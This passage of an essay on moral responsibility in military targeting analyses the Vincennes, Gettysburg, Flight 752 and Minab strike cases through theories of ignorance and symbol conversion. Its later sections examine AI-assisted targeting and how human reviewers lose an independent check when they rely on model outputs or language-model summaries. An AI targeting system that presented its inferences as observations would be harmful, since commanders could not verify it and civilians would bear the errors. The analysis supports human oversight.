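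The coordination centre could have provided the most useful check, because its information didn't come from the misaligned radar. The military had Flight 752's flight plan and civil radar data, and had cleared it to start its engines. The defence publication Janes (2020) suggested that the centre might have realised what was wrong if the operator's message had arrived.

How Hew's second condition applies depends on the time we consider. At five in the morning, the crew probably had the means to check their alignment, and failing to use them looks like Aristotle's careless ignorance. By 06:14, the operator had seconds left and nothing on his display indicated the error. If a colleague had done the alignment, the carelessness wasn't his, and the Iranian report doesn't identify who was at fault.

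But he did know that nobody had answered him. Even without discovering the misalignment, he could see that his picture was unconfirmed, so he was in much the same position as the driver with the fogged-up windscreen. He may have thought that waiting would let a cruise missile through. That makes his decision easier to understand, but he was still gambling, and he did so as a moral agent.

### When the label comes from a trained model

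A technician can find and correct the fault in a misaligned radar, but there may be no comparable fault to find when a trained model wrongly labels a warehouse as a missile store. The ICRC warns that users of machine-learning systems may be unable to scrutinise an output even when they are willing to.

Devitt thinks we can still trust such a system if it proves reliable in tests, since reliabilism doesn't require anyone to inspect the system's reasons. We already trust sniffer dogs this way. A handler can't ask a dog why it sat down beside a suitcase, but she can hide samples in other suitcases and count how many it finds. Analysts could similarly give a model recent images from the area where they are working, showing sites they know from other sources, and check how it labels them.

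Such tests have limits in war. The ICRC says that machine-learning systems are more prone to unpredictable failures, including some that no test could anticipate, and that enemy deception can quickly make their training data obsolete. For example, last month's success rate may no longer apply if the enemy repaints its lorries.

A model's average accuracy can also mislead an operator. A model that is right 95% of the time overall might be right about 99% of tanks in open desert but only 60% of lorries in a town. An operator looking at a lorry in a town needs the 60% figure but may not have it.

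An operator can compare the output with information that has not passed through the model. The ICRC recommends designing systems so that users can do this, and doubts that relying on a single system's output would meet a commander's legal duty to assess all the available information. Devitt gives the example of a drone that normally confirms a target through its own image classifier, a human operator and outside intelligence. If it loses communications and has only the classifier, it may have to withdraw. A confidence score is not an independent check, because it comes from the same model as the label.

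### How much a second source helps

The number of errors a reviewer catches can depend on what information they check against. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. Two reviewers each check the whole list and mistakenly reject 5% of the 900 correct targets. The first has an independent source, such as recent photographs that the system never used, and catches 80 of the errors. The second sees only the record behind each proposal and catches 10, perhaps those where the coordinates don't match the description.

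| | Reviewer with an independent source | Reviewer with only the record |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets rejected | 80 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Correct targets rejected | 45 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Targets approved | 875 | 945 |
| Wrong targets among those approved | 20 (2.3%) | 90 (9.5%) |

If nobody reviewed the list, 10% of the strikes would hit wrong targets. The second reviewer reduces this by only half a percentage point, and she rejects 45 good targets along with 10 bad ones. Yet she may work just as hard as the first reviewer, and investigators who saw only how many targets each had approved might think her slightly less strict. Adding colleagues who read the same record wouldn't help much, because an outdated entry, like the one behind the Minab strike, looks the same to all of them.

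The figure of 80 is an assumption, and real sources are often less independent than they appear. Two databases may have copied the same entry from a third, or the model that proposed the target may also have labelled the photographs. A reviewer can't tell whether two sources are independent unless she knows where each got its information.

The second reviewer may understand every proposal perfectly and so meet Hew's first condition. Whether she is responsible for the 90 wrong targets depends on what she knows about the system. If she has good reason to trust the record and nobody has told her how often it is wrong, she is in a similar position to the nurse. But if she knows that nearly one in ten of her approvals is a mistake, she knows that about 90 of the 945 targets she approves will be wrong, though she can't tell which. She is then responsible for continuing on those terms, as are the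 superiors who set them.

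## How meaning is lost between people and machines: the USS Vincennes

Much of what a commander sees on a screen has already passed through several people and machines. To pass something on, a person has to turn what she means into words, numbers or a label, which Hew calls down conversion. The recipient has to recover her meaning from these symbols, which he calls up conversion.

Suppose a waiter writes "table 6, no nuts" on a slip for the kitchen because the woman at that table is allergic to nuts. While the cook is busy, she moves to table 9 and a man sits down at table 6. The colleague who collects the plate will look for the woman if he remembers her, but if he goes by the number, he will serve the man. This can happen even though the slip was correct when the waiter wrote it and nobody misread it.

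Hew argues that two exchanges failed in a similar way aboard the cruiser USS Vincennes shortly before it shot down an Iranian airliner on July 3, 1988. He took both from Klein's list of fifteen problems, choosing ones that Klein thought had a high impact.

### Seven minutes over the Persian Gulf

Iran and Iraq had been at war since 1980, and American warships were in the Gulf to escort tankers. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked one of them, USS Stark. New orders then made clear that captains did not have to wait for an attacker to fire first. In the days before July 3, intelligence reports warned of an Iranian attack over the Independence Day weekend. Iran had also moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport its air force shared with airlines.

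Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry. Its report, the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), reconstructs the morning from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. At about 9:45 local time, Iranian gunboats fired on a helicopter from the Vincennes. The Vincennes and another American ship approached the boats and opened fire at 10:13.

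Four minutes later, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late. The Vincennes detected it 47 nautical miles (87 kilometres) away, flying towards the ship. Aegis, the ship's combat system, tracked it accurately from then on.

| Local time | Distance (nautical miles) | Altitude (feet) | Speed (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:18 | 44 | 2,500 | 232 |
| 10:19 | 40 | 4,000 | 303 |
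| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 | 334 |
| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 | 350 |
| 10:22 | 20 | 10,000 | 360 |
| 10:23 | 16 | 11,230 | 371 |
| 10:24 | 12 | 12,370 | 380 |
| Missile impact | 8 | 13,500 | 383 |

At 10:17 an operator labelled the contact "unknown, assumed enemy". The identification supervisor looked at a timetable of civil flights, but Flight 655 was scheduled to leave at 9:50. From 10:19 the ship broadcast warnings on the military and civil distress frequencies. The pilot probably wasn't listening to the civil one, since he was busy with the climb and with two sets of air traffic controllers.

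At 10:20 the supervisor announced that the contact had sent an Iranian military code and was possibly an F-14. A colleague labeled the track "F-14" on the large display in front of the captain, Will Rogers. At about the same time, one of the ship's two guns jammed. The ship, moving at 30 knots, turned to keep the other gun pointed at the gunboats, so sharply that books and equipment fell off the consoles.

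At 10:21 the captain's air-defence adviser told the regional commander that the Vincennes would fire on an Iranian F-14 at 20 nautical miles unless it turned away. The commander agreed, but told the ship to warn the plane first. Another officer jumped up and told Captain Rogers that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him.

Rogers held his fire when the contact reached 20 miles. Over the next two minutes, crew members called out that it was descending. He turned the firing key just after 10:24, having known about the contact as a possible threat for less than four minutes. Two missiles hit the airliner 8 miles from the ship, killing all 290 people aboard.

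### A reply from another aircraft

Transponders reply in several modes. Airliners use Mode III, which military aircraft can also use. Mode II is for military aircraft, and the ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14s were using the code 1100 in that mode. Flight 655 sent a Mode III code, 6760, from take-off until the missiles hit.

The identification supervisor had a separate indicator for these replies. When he selected a contact, the indicator picked up replies from the area around the contact's position at that moment, and it stayed on that area unless he moved it by hand. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The airliner flew towards the ship, but the indicator was still picking up replies from the airport. When a Mode II reply appeared, he assumed it came from the airliner.

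In Hew's terms, the supervisor wanted to know what the approaching aircraft was, but selecting it produced a question about a place. The reply was probably true of something at that place, and he then treated it as a fact about the aircraft.

The tapes show how long the operator kept the airliner selected, and that the ship's main system never recorded a Mode II reply from it. The source of the reply is inferred. Layers of air near the sea were channelling radio waves that morning, so a signal from an aircraft on the ground could have reached the ship. Investigators thought the reply might have come from a fighter or a transport aircraft, but they never identified the aircraft.

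Hew describes even the indicator's position as plausible speculation, which is more cautious than the official finding. He also gives a different account of how the reply became attached to the airliner, in which the display put the reply next to the airliner's symbol and the two together depicted an approaching Iranian military aircraft. He calls this a syntactic process because it combined symbols that were close together on the screen, although the aircraft they stood for were far apart.

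But according to the US Department of Defense, the main system kept the reply and the track separate, and the supervisor connected them himself. That makes his mistake look less like mindless rule-following. He may have understood what a Mode II reply meant and been wrong only about where it came from. If so, his mistake was not checking the source, which falls under Hew's second condition rather than the first.

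### What was 4474 doing?

The Vincennes initially gave the airliner track number 4474. USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away that shared its radar picture over a data link, had numbered the same contact 4131. Aegis matched the two tracks, kept 4131 and released 4474 for reuse. It did this automatically and without alerting anyone, according to *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis that draws on interviews with Rogers.

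In Rogers's account, another American ship then happened to give the number 4474 to an A-6, a US Navy attack aircraft over the Gulf of Oman. A British warship joined the data link and brought the A-6's track with it. When the airliner was 20 miles away, Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" He meant the aircraft coming towards him. Someone typed 4474 on a keypad and got the data for the A-6, which was descending and accelerating. Rogers recalled the answer as a descent from 12,000 feet at 459 knots. If the operator had selected the approaching symbol with the cursor, he would have seen an aircraft at about 10,000 feet and 360 knots.

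Hew compares the number to a dangling pointer, a well-known fault in computer programs. A pointer is a stored address that a program uses to find something in memory, such as a customer's record. If the program deletes that record but keeps the address, and later stores another customer's record in the same place, the address leads to the wrong customer. The program may not crash, so the fault is hard to notice. Likewise, the operator would have known something was wrong if 4474 had returned nothing, but it returned a real aircraft with a believable height and speed, so he had less reason to be suspicious.

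The tapes confirm part of this story. At 10:22, someone at a fire-control console called up track 4474 for five seconds. The track belonged to an aircraft 110 miles to the south-east, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. But the tapes don't show why the operator called it up or whether he told anyone what he saw. The account of Rogers's question comes from his own later recollection, because nobody recorded the crew's internal voice circuits.

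In five seconds, an operator could read out an altitude, or could see that an aircraft 110 miles away can't be the one 20 miles away and drop it. The same entry on the tapes could therefore come from an operator who read out the number without thinking about the aircraft, or from one who noticed the mistake.

The official report says that no tracks were mixed up over the data link. However, this finding concerns whether two aircraft shared track number 4131, so it doesn't rule out confusion over the reuse of 4474.

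Dotterway tried to show that crew members had been reading the A-6's data. She compared the tapes with 18 altitudes that 12 of them remembered. Until 10:22 most of these were fairly accurate, but after that most were thousands of feet too low. She removed the memories that were within 2,000 feet of the tapes, along with two that fitted neither pattern. The rest showed a clear descent, with a correlation between time and altitude of −0.84, compared with −0.49 for all 18. This is weak evidence, because removing the memories that match a climb is likely to make a descent look clearer.

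Her evidence on speed is better. Two crew members remembered the contact flying at 445 and 450 knots, which is close to the A-6's speed of 448 and well above the airliner's maximum of 385. But the crew remembered the low altitudes together with distances of 15 miles or less, which fit the airliner and not the A-6. Track 4474 disappeared from the ship's system 40 seconds after the operator called it up, so it was gone by about 10:23:45 at the latest. The captain's altitude information was correct until roughly then. The A-6 may have started the belief that the contact was diving, but it can't have been the source of the later figures. Rogers told Dotterway that the track number was only one piece of the puzzle.

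### Stress, altitude and the captain's attention

Fogarty was puzzled that several witnesses remembered a descent when the tapes showed a steady climb, so he asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist for advice. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously distort information to fit what they expect. The tactical information coordinator, the crew member who mattered most, was convinced that the contact was an F-14. He reported its approach over the internal circuit whenever he could, and by the end he was yelling.

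The public explanation also cited stress. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* quotes Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying that the crew had acted under severe stress. When the findings first leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that overwrought sailors had misread the radar data.

Stress helps explain why people didn't check what they heard, but it doesn't explain as well why they believed these particular things. The F-14 label began with what was probably a genuine military code. If Rogers is right about his question, a calm operator who typed 4474 would still have got the A-6. Hew's account explains how a crew can get a false picture from accurate data without anyone misreading a figure. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on what Aegis recorded.

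The false altitude reports may also involve a failed up conversion, though Hew doesn't discuss them in this way. Investigators suggested that the coordinator might have called out only the distance, which listeners took for altitude, or that he had confused the two figures on his own display. Either mistake would make an aircraft closing from 11 miles to 9 seem to drop from 11,000 feet to 9,000. This matches the reports as described by General George Crist, who headed US Central Command: a descent of 1,000 feet per mile. The coordinator also remembered the contact being at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away. He testified that he had reported a falling altitude, so his listeners can't have been solely to blame, but he may have misread distance as altitude on his display.

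Another altitude figure was accurate but came from the wrong moment. Several crew members remembered 7,800 feet, and the ship's report that evening said the aircraft had been at that height and descending. According to the tapes, the airliner was at that altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit it, as it fell towards the sea. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe first told the public the plane had been diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet.

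Crowe and Crist disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because the contact was still closing, unidentified and silent. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Neither could resolve the question from the tapes.

The displays made such mistakes harder to catch. The large screens in front of the captain couldn't show altitude, so somebody had to read it from a small text display and say it aloud. Rogers had a text display too, but he usually left it to operators he considered better trained to use it. The incident prompted much research on how to design such displays.

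Rogers was also focused on the gunboats, which he considered the more immediate danger. He had placed his most trusted air-defence officer beside him as his adviser and given him radio duties. A less experienced officer took over the console that normally coordinated the ship's air defence. Crist thought the decision was sound when Rogers made it, but concluded that it had removed a check on the information reaching the captain.

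Other critics focus on command decisions. According to Wikipedia's *Iran Air Flight 655*, some analysts blamed Rogers for being too aggressive, and Iran accused the United States of repeatedly provoking its forces before recklessly shooting down the aircraft. Hew's account is of little help in judging these criticisms, because we can't determine from down and up conversion whether the ship should have been fighting gunboats under a civil air route.

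The crew of USS Sides had similar data on the same aircraft but reached a different conclusion. Two of them remembered identifying it as a "Haj flight", the crews' term for flights named after the pilgrimage to Mecca. Their captain considered what the symbols meant and judged the aircraft harmless because of its path, its lack of radar emissions, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships and what had happened on earlier occasions. His task was easier because he wasn't fighting gunboats and the aircraft wasn't flying towards his ship. According to Rogers, nobody passed the Sides captain's assessment to the Vincennes.

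### An error or a loss of moral agency?

Rogers could say what he thought he was firing at and why. He gave the inquiry more than a dozen reasons, including the airfield the contact had left, its course towards his ship and its silence. He had also planned to fire at 20 miles but held off because his crew had detected no radar signals that would mark the contact as a fighter. Someone applying a rule by rote would have fired at 20 miles. This suggests that Rogers was thinking about the aircraft the symbol represented, even though he was wrong about it.

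In defending Rogers, however, Crowe argued that even without the F-14 label, the contact would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. If so, the decision came close to the tired sailor's rule about unknown tracks, under which the aircraft's identity hardly matters. But Rogers's delay is evidence that he was not simply following such a rule.

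He could have checked only some of his information. He or his adviser could have read the correct altitude from a text display at any time. But like the nurse with the mislabelled vial, he had no practical way of learning, in the middle of a battle, that the Mode II reply had probably come from the airport.

The adviser had less excuse for the altitude error. Crist issued him a letter of censure for not looking at the display in front of him before telling the captain that the aircraft was descending. The adviser said he had no reason to doubt colleagues he knew to be reliable. Crowe thought the letter inappropriate, and the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn. They were arguing about whether the adviser had been negligent, a question that makes sense only if he was a moral agent.

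Whoever typed 4474 was the person on the ship most like Searle's man, if he typed it without thinking about what the captain meant. But he acted mindlessly for a few seconds at most, and he didn't decide to fire. Hew concedes that confirming his original suspicion, that the ship's layout had caused purely syntactic processing, would amount to solving the philosophical problem of how we can know other minds. The Vincennes investigators lacked even the usual outward evidence, because they couldn't recover what Rogers and his adviser had done at their consoles.

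Hew might reply that an error can remove moral agency for a particular act. If Rogers was blamelessly ignorant that the aircraft was an airliner, we can't blame him for shooting down an airliner, although he was still responsible for firing at what he took to be a fighter. But the same would be true of an officer deceived by an enemy's forged letter, even though nobody in that case processed symbols mindlessly. If every excusable mistake counts as a loss of moral agency, the Chinese Room adds little to Aristotle's account of ignorance. Hew claims only to have shown that command systems pose a hazard to moral agency, and the Vincennes case supports this better than it supports the claim that Rogers lost his moral agency.

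### USS Gettysburg, 2024

On December 22, 2024, another American cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an F/A-18 fighter from its own carrier group over the Red Sea. A second missile narrowly missed another F/A-18. Both aviators in the first jet ejected and survived. Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing drones and missiles at the group, and the cruiser's crew mistook the jet, which was coming in to land on the carrier, for an anti-ship missile. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) summarises the findings of the Navy's investigation, published a year after the incident, as a rapid series of missteps after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

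Identification data failed here too, but in a different way. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's system for reading transponders had several intermittent faults, and sometimes displayed old replies or failed to match replies to the tracks the ship shared with others. The sailors on watch didn't know it wasn't working. The data link that ships and aircraft use to share their positions had also failed repeatedly in the preceding days and hours.

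On the Vincennes, a reply that probably came from another aircraft made an airliner look like a fighter. The Gettysburg's crew lacked reliable replies to show that the jets were friendly. The faults in matching replies to tracks are the closest parallel, since both crews depended on matching a reply to the right aircraft. TWZ doesn't report anything like the reuse of track number 4474.

Missing replies can be as misleading as wrong ones. If a crew sees no friendly reply, either the aircraft isn't friendly or the equipment has failed. Sailors who think their equipment works will naturally conclude that the aircraft isn't friendly, even if they understand every symbol on the screen. If the equipment has failed, they need to know about the fault, and Hew's second condition requires this kind of knowledge.

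The two inquiries reached opposite verdicts on the captains. Fogarty judged that Rogers had acted prudently and recommended no disciplinary action against anyone. The Gettysburg investigators called the decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent", partly because the captain had been able to understand and reduce the problems with his equipment and his crew's skills. Their reasoning is close to Aristotle's view of careless ignorance.

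The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shooting to too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that crew members did not speak up firmly enough to stop a mistake. It does not mention the transponder system or the data link. But one Navy officer told reporters, including one from TWZ, that the identification problem wasn't limited to cruisers, and another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

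## A school recorded as a military site: the Minab strike

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, while children were inside. An American targeting database listed the building as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Unlike the captain of the Vincennes, who had less than four minutes to find out what a symbol stood for, the US military had years to find out that the building had become a school.

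### The strike and the death toll

After the war began that morning, the school announced that it was closing, and staff phoned parents and asked them to collect their children. Airwars (2026), which documents civilian deaths in war, reports that many parents of children who died had half an hour's notice or less. One teacher who survived was in the yard with her preschoolers at about 11:16 when the first missile hit the school steps. She remembered a second missile hitting the building less than a minute later.

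The missiles were Tomahawks, which US Navy ships fire at targets on land. Munitions experts thought pictures of the fragments were consistent with that weapon, and the United States is the only country in the war known to have it, as legal analysts at Just Security point out. Satellite images show at least seven explosions along a line about 325 metres long that includes the school and the Guard's naval base next door, according to *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, a Reuters investigation in The Business Standard.

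The Iranian authorities' count of the dead rose quickly over the first few days. Amnesty International (2026) reported the authorities' figure of 168 in March, and the International Commission of Jurists' *ICJ Oral statement at HRC urgent debate on protection of children* gives a higher one. In April the Minab prosecutor lowered the official count after an investigation that relied partly on DNA tests. Airwars compiled its own list of names from dozens of sources. A fact-finding mission of independent experts, which the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022, counted at least 178 civilians killed in two American strikes that day. According to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, 22 of them died in the other strike, on a sports centre in Lamerd. The United States denies carrying out the Lamerd strike.

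| Source | Killed at the school in Minab |
|---|---|
| International Commission of Jurists | at least 175 |
| Iranian authorities, March | 168 |
| Minab prosecutor, April | 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers |
| UN mission, September | 156 (178 minus the 22 in Lamerd) |
| Airwars, October | at least 157, including 123 children |

The school taught boys on the ground floor and girls upstairs, though many reports call it a girls' school. Of the 120 pupils in the prosecutor's count, 73 were boys.

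The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In May US Central Command head Admiral Brad Cooper told Congress that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. Lotz (2026), in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*, recounts that President Trump said in June that "nobody did that on purpose". Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, according to Stewart and Ali (2026) in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In mid-September the Pentagon said only that the investigation was continuing and that it had nothing to announce, according to Yeung (2026) in CNN's *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime*. Most of what we know about the American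 side of the strike therefore comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

### How the military label survived

The school building used to be part of the naval base. AP's study of satellite images and maps, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried in July, found that it was later fenced off and converted into a school. The new walls had separate entrances. A play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017, and more walls went up around a neighbouring clinic in 2022, as The Philadelphia Inquirer had reported in March. The school's website, which included photographs, had been online for years.

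Bloomberg reported in September that some American intelligence analysts had noticed the change, citing officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account. The analysts' observation never reached the military's main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Guard facility. Just Security similarly describes the central finding of an earlier, preliminary inquiry as a targeting error that resulted from outdated coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service.

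A play area was visible at the site by 2017, so the label had been wrong for more than eight years when the missiles hit. Anyone who opened the entry during that time would have found a location and a category, but no indication that a colleague knew the label was wrong.

Three sources told CNN that officers had also been repeatedly warned to re-verify old intelligence before using it, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The sources said that senior officials bypassed these warnings and that this contributed directly to the strike. As reported, the warnings were about the intelligence behind targets in Iran, some of it years out of date, and not about this building in particular. The strike therefore happened even though the military knew that many of its records were old and that this building was a school.

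### A label that outlived its fact

Suppose a restaurant keeps a card for each regular customer, and one card reads "no allergies". The customer later develops a nut allergy and tells a waiter, who writes it in his own notebook but doesn't update the card. A month later, a different waiter, who knows only what is on the card, serves the customer walnut cake. Nothing on the card suggests that information is missing or uncertain, so the second waiter has no reason to look for a notebook.

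The analysts who noticed the school were like the first waiter. Any note they made was what Hew calls a down conversion, because it turned what they knew into symbols that others could use. But the note did not help people who worked from a different set of records. Those people succeeded at the up conversion, because they took an entry for a Guard facility to mean a Guard facility, as its writer had intended.

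This makes Minab an awkward example of Hew's idea that meaning gets lost between people and machines. The old meaning came through intact but was no longer true, and the new meaning was lost because nobody sent it to the right place, not because somebody misread it. An officer who saw the entry and pictured sailors and weapons stores would have been thinking about what the symbol stood for, unlike the person in Searle's room. She would have met Hew's first condition but failed his second, which requires a commander to be able to establish that her picture is true.

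The error also differs from the one on the Vincennes. If Rogers's account is right, his crew typed in track number 4474 and got accurate, up-to-date figures for the wrong aircraft. In Minab the coordinates led to the right building, but the description of it was out of date. Programmers call this kind of fault a stale cache. A cache is a copy of data that a program keeps so that it doesn't have to fetch the original each time. If the original changes and nobody refreshes the copy, the program carries on using the old data.

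The two errors need different checks. The operator on the Vincennes could have caught his mistake by noticing how far away track 4474 was. In Minab, a similar check of the database coordinates against the building in the missile's flight plan would have shown a match, and better aim would not have helped. To catch the error, someone had to compare the database entry with the building as it was in 2026.

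A building's label also goes out of date more easily than a track's position, because a ship's radar automatically updates an aircraft's position every few seconds, while a database entry stays the same until a person changes it. If the entry doesn't mention a school, the reader can't tell from it whether there is no school or nobody recorded one. The missing friendly replies on the Gettysburg were misleading in a similar way.

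### Did anyone know of the risk?

The UN mission's report, published in September, complicates the old-label explanation in two ways. First, the mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to AP, so it wasn't hit by a stray missile or damaged by the attack on the base next door. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writing for the campaigning site Antiwar.com, describes this as a finding that the United States intentionally targeted a school building. That's accurate if it means that the Americans aimed at that building. Aiming at it knowing that it was a school would be much worse, and the mission did not find that they did so. Aristotle's examples of ignorance include the similar case of Merope, who mistakes her own son for an enemy and so means to attack the man in front of her without meaning to attack her son.

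The UN mission found that the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site without adequately verifying it, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), a Reuters report. If so, the old entry was not the only reason for the strike. The two may have supported each other, since a tip that a commander is inside a Guard building sounds reasonable, while the same tip about a primary school should make an analyst ask why he is there. That is a guess, though, and the tip could equally have been enough by itself.

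In the mission's view, the failure went beyond negligence to recklessness because the United States struck "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The mission had asked to meet American officials but got no reply, so it had to rely on outside evidence to infer what they knew. The US State Department said it gave the report no credibility.

If the decision was reckless, it would be more like that of the driver with the fogged-up windscreen than that of the nurse with the mislabelled vial. The warnings CNN reported also suggest recklessness, since an officer who uses intelligence after hearing that it is years old is taking a gamble. But the mission's finding is about a state, and moral agency belongs to people. According to published accounts, some analysts knew that the building was a school, and senior officers knew that much of the intelligence was old.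 The person who approved this target may have known neither fact, or may have heard the warnings and gone ahead, in which case she would be much more to blame.

The US military as a whole could be said to have known enough not to fire. That is a reason to criticise how the organisation handled its knowledge, but, as with the systems reply to Searle, it does not mean that whoever gave the order had that knowledge.

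### The dispute over AI's part

The main explanation offered in March was old data. The New York Times first reported that outdated targeting information might be to blame, and two anonymous sources then told Reuters the same. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) drew the same tentative conclusion from images of the site. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reported that it was still unclear whether AI had played any part.

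According to Chennamkulath, Bloomberg reported in September that the inquiry found a chain of failures, including outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Erfan (2026) names only AI as the cause in his headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, although his summary of Bloomberg's report also mentions outdated satellite images and staffing cuts.

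The two explanations are compatible. Someone classified the site correctly at the time, and people then failed to update the entry for years, none of which required AI. But AI could have made the consequences worse. Software that assembles target lists can include an old entry among hundreds of others, and the finished list may look newly researched even when some of its entries are not. The software can also shorten the time between opening a record and striking the site, leaving less time in which someone might order a new photograph. In that case, the software's output would be as accurate as its data, and the harm would come from how much people trusted it and how quickly they acted.

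"Heavy reliance" might mean that software proposed the school as a target, that it matched a weapon to a target planners had chosen months earlier, or that staff no longer did a check they used to do by hand. The published strike totals for the Maven Smart System don't show what the system did with this target. Until the Pentagon publishes its inquiry, nobody outside the department can see how much weight the investigators gave to each cause.

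Human planners working without AI from the same database, at the pace of an earlier war, would have made the same mistake more slowly if they had read only the entry. If the slower pace had left them time to look at recent images, they might have seen the playground. The case against the AI is therefore much stronger if it replaced a check of recent images that planners would otherwise have made.

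Technology available in February 2026 could also have helped catch the error. A computer-vision model trained to recognise schools could have flagged a mismatch between the entry and a recent picture, and a web search might have found the school's website. But someone would have had to set up the software to look for reasons not to strike as well as for targets.

### What a person's approval could add

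Nothing in these accounts suggests that an autonomous weapon chose the school. A person ordered the Tomahawk launch, so by the usual definition there was a human in the loop. That order gave the strike its authority under the chain of command, and it meant that somebody had at least one chance to say no.

However, approval doesn't by itself add any information about the target. If the approver saw little beyond the database entry, she was in the same position as the reviewer who has only the record behind each proposal. The Minab entry probably contained no contradiction for her to catch.

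She needed a source that did not depend on the entry. Wes Bryant, a retired master sergeant and former Pentagon adviser quoted by Newswav, lists the questions he thinks nobody went back to ask, beginning with "Is this still actually a military target?" Recent satellite images were available commercially, and the analysts' observations were available, at least in principle, in the military's intelligence system.

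The answer would not necessarily have been obvious. A walled building beside a naval base could be a barracks, where soldiers might also play sports. A teachers' union representative told AP that the school was one of more than 30 with the same name that served families with close ties to the Guard or other state institutions. An analyst searching in a hurry might have found that connection and thought it confirmed the military label, even though the children of Guard members are civilians.

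However, some analysts did recognise the change from the evidence they had, and the UN mission considered the school clearly identifiable as civilian. There was also no obvious tactical reason to hurry, since the building would still be there the next day. The tip about a commander might have been a reason, because he could leave, but the planners could have checked the building long before anyone reported him there.

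Whoever approved the strike may have had little chance to do this herself, especially if it was one of many approved on the first day of a war. But if the warnings about old intelligence had reached her, she would have known that the entry might be years out of date. That was reason enough to ask for a recent picture before approving the strike, even if she did not suspect that the building was a school.

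## When a language model does the interpreting

The database entry for the Minab school gave a location and a category, so readers had to picture the building themselves. A language model could turn the same entry into a sentence: "The compound houses a unit of the Revolutionary Guard and adjoins its naval base." The sentence is easier to understand and sounds better informed, but it adds no evidence about who is inside.

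### From symbols to sentences

On a map display, the operator has to work out for herself what the evidence means, and she may notice when she can't. A fluent summary reads as if somebody had already worked that out. She still has to understand the words, but that takes little effort, and the language model did the harder work of interpreting the evidence before the text reached her.

Suppose a drone films four lorries leaving a depot at dusk, and an intercepted message mentions rockets going north that night. A map would show these as two separate marks, and an analyst would have to decide whether they were connected. A language model may instead write, "Four lorries carrying rockets left the depot at dusk, heading north." Nobody saw rockets on the lorries, and the model inferred them by connecting the film to the message. That connection may be right, but a reader can't tell from the sentence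 which parts were inferred.

An officer who reads this sentence easily meets Hew's first condition, whether or not the software understood anything, because she knows what lorries and rockets are. His second condition is harder to meet, because she can't establish that the sentence is true if she never sees the film or the message.

Asking a commander to explain a contact also reveals less if she has read a summary. She can give a plausible explanation, but she may be repeating the summary without having considered whether it's true.

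Inferences can also build up over time. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, describe a hypothetical system that maintains the picture of a battle from one watch to the next. The officer taking over receives the system's earlier inferences along with the observations and can't tell them apart.

The Pentagon is building systems that do some of this interpreting. In June 2026 it announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents that will continuously scan intelligence feeds and give commanders targeting options "within seconds", according to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026). CDO Magazine quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, as saying the network keeps "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision".

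### Davidovic's argument

Two months earlier, the philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2026) had argued in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that some AI agents make this impossible. These agents connect a language model to tools such as databases and sensors. The model plans steps towards a goal, carries them out with the tools, checks the results and repeats until it reaches the goal. She thought it was unclear how far armed forces had got with such agents, but expected them to spread because they are well suited to data fusion, which combines reports from many sources into one picture, and battle management, which directs forces as events unfold.

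With minor changes of wording, her argument runs as follows:

1. When agents built on language models fuse data or manage a battle, they take over initiative, interpretation, the division of goals into sub-goals, and memory.
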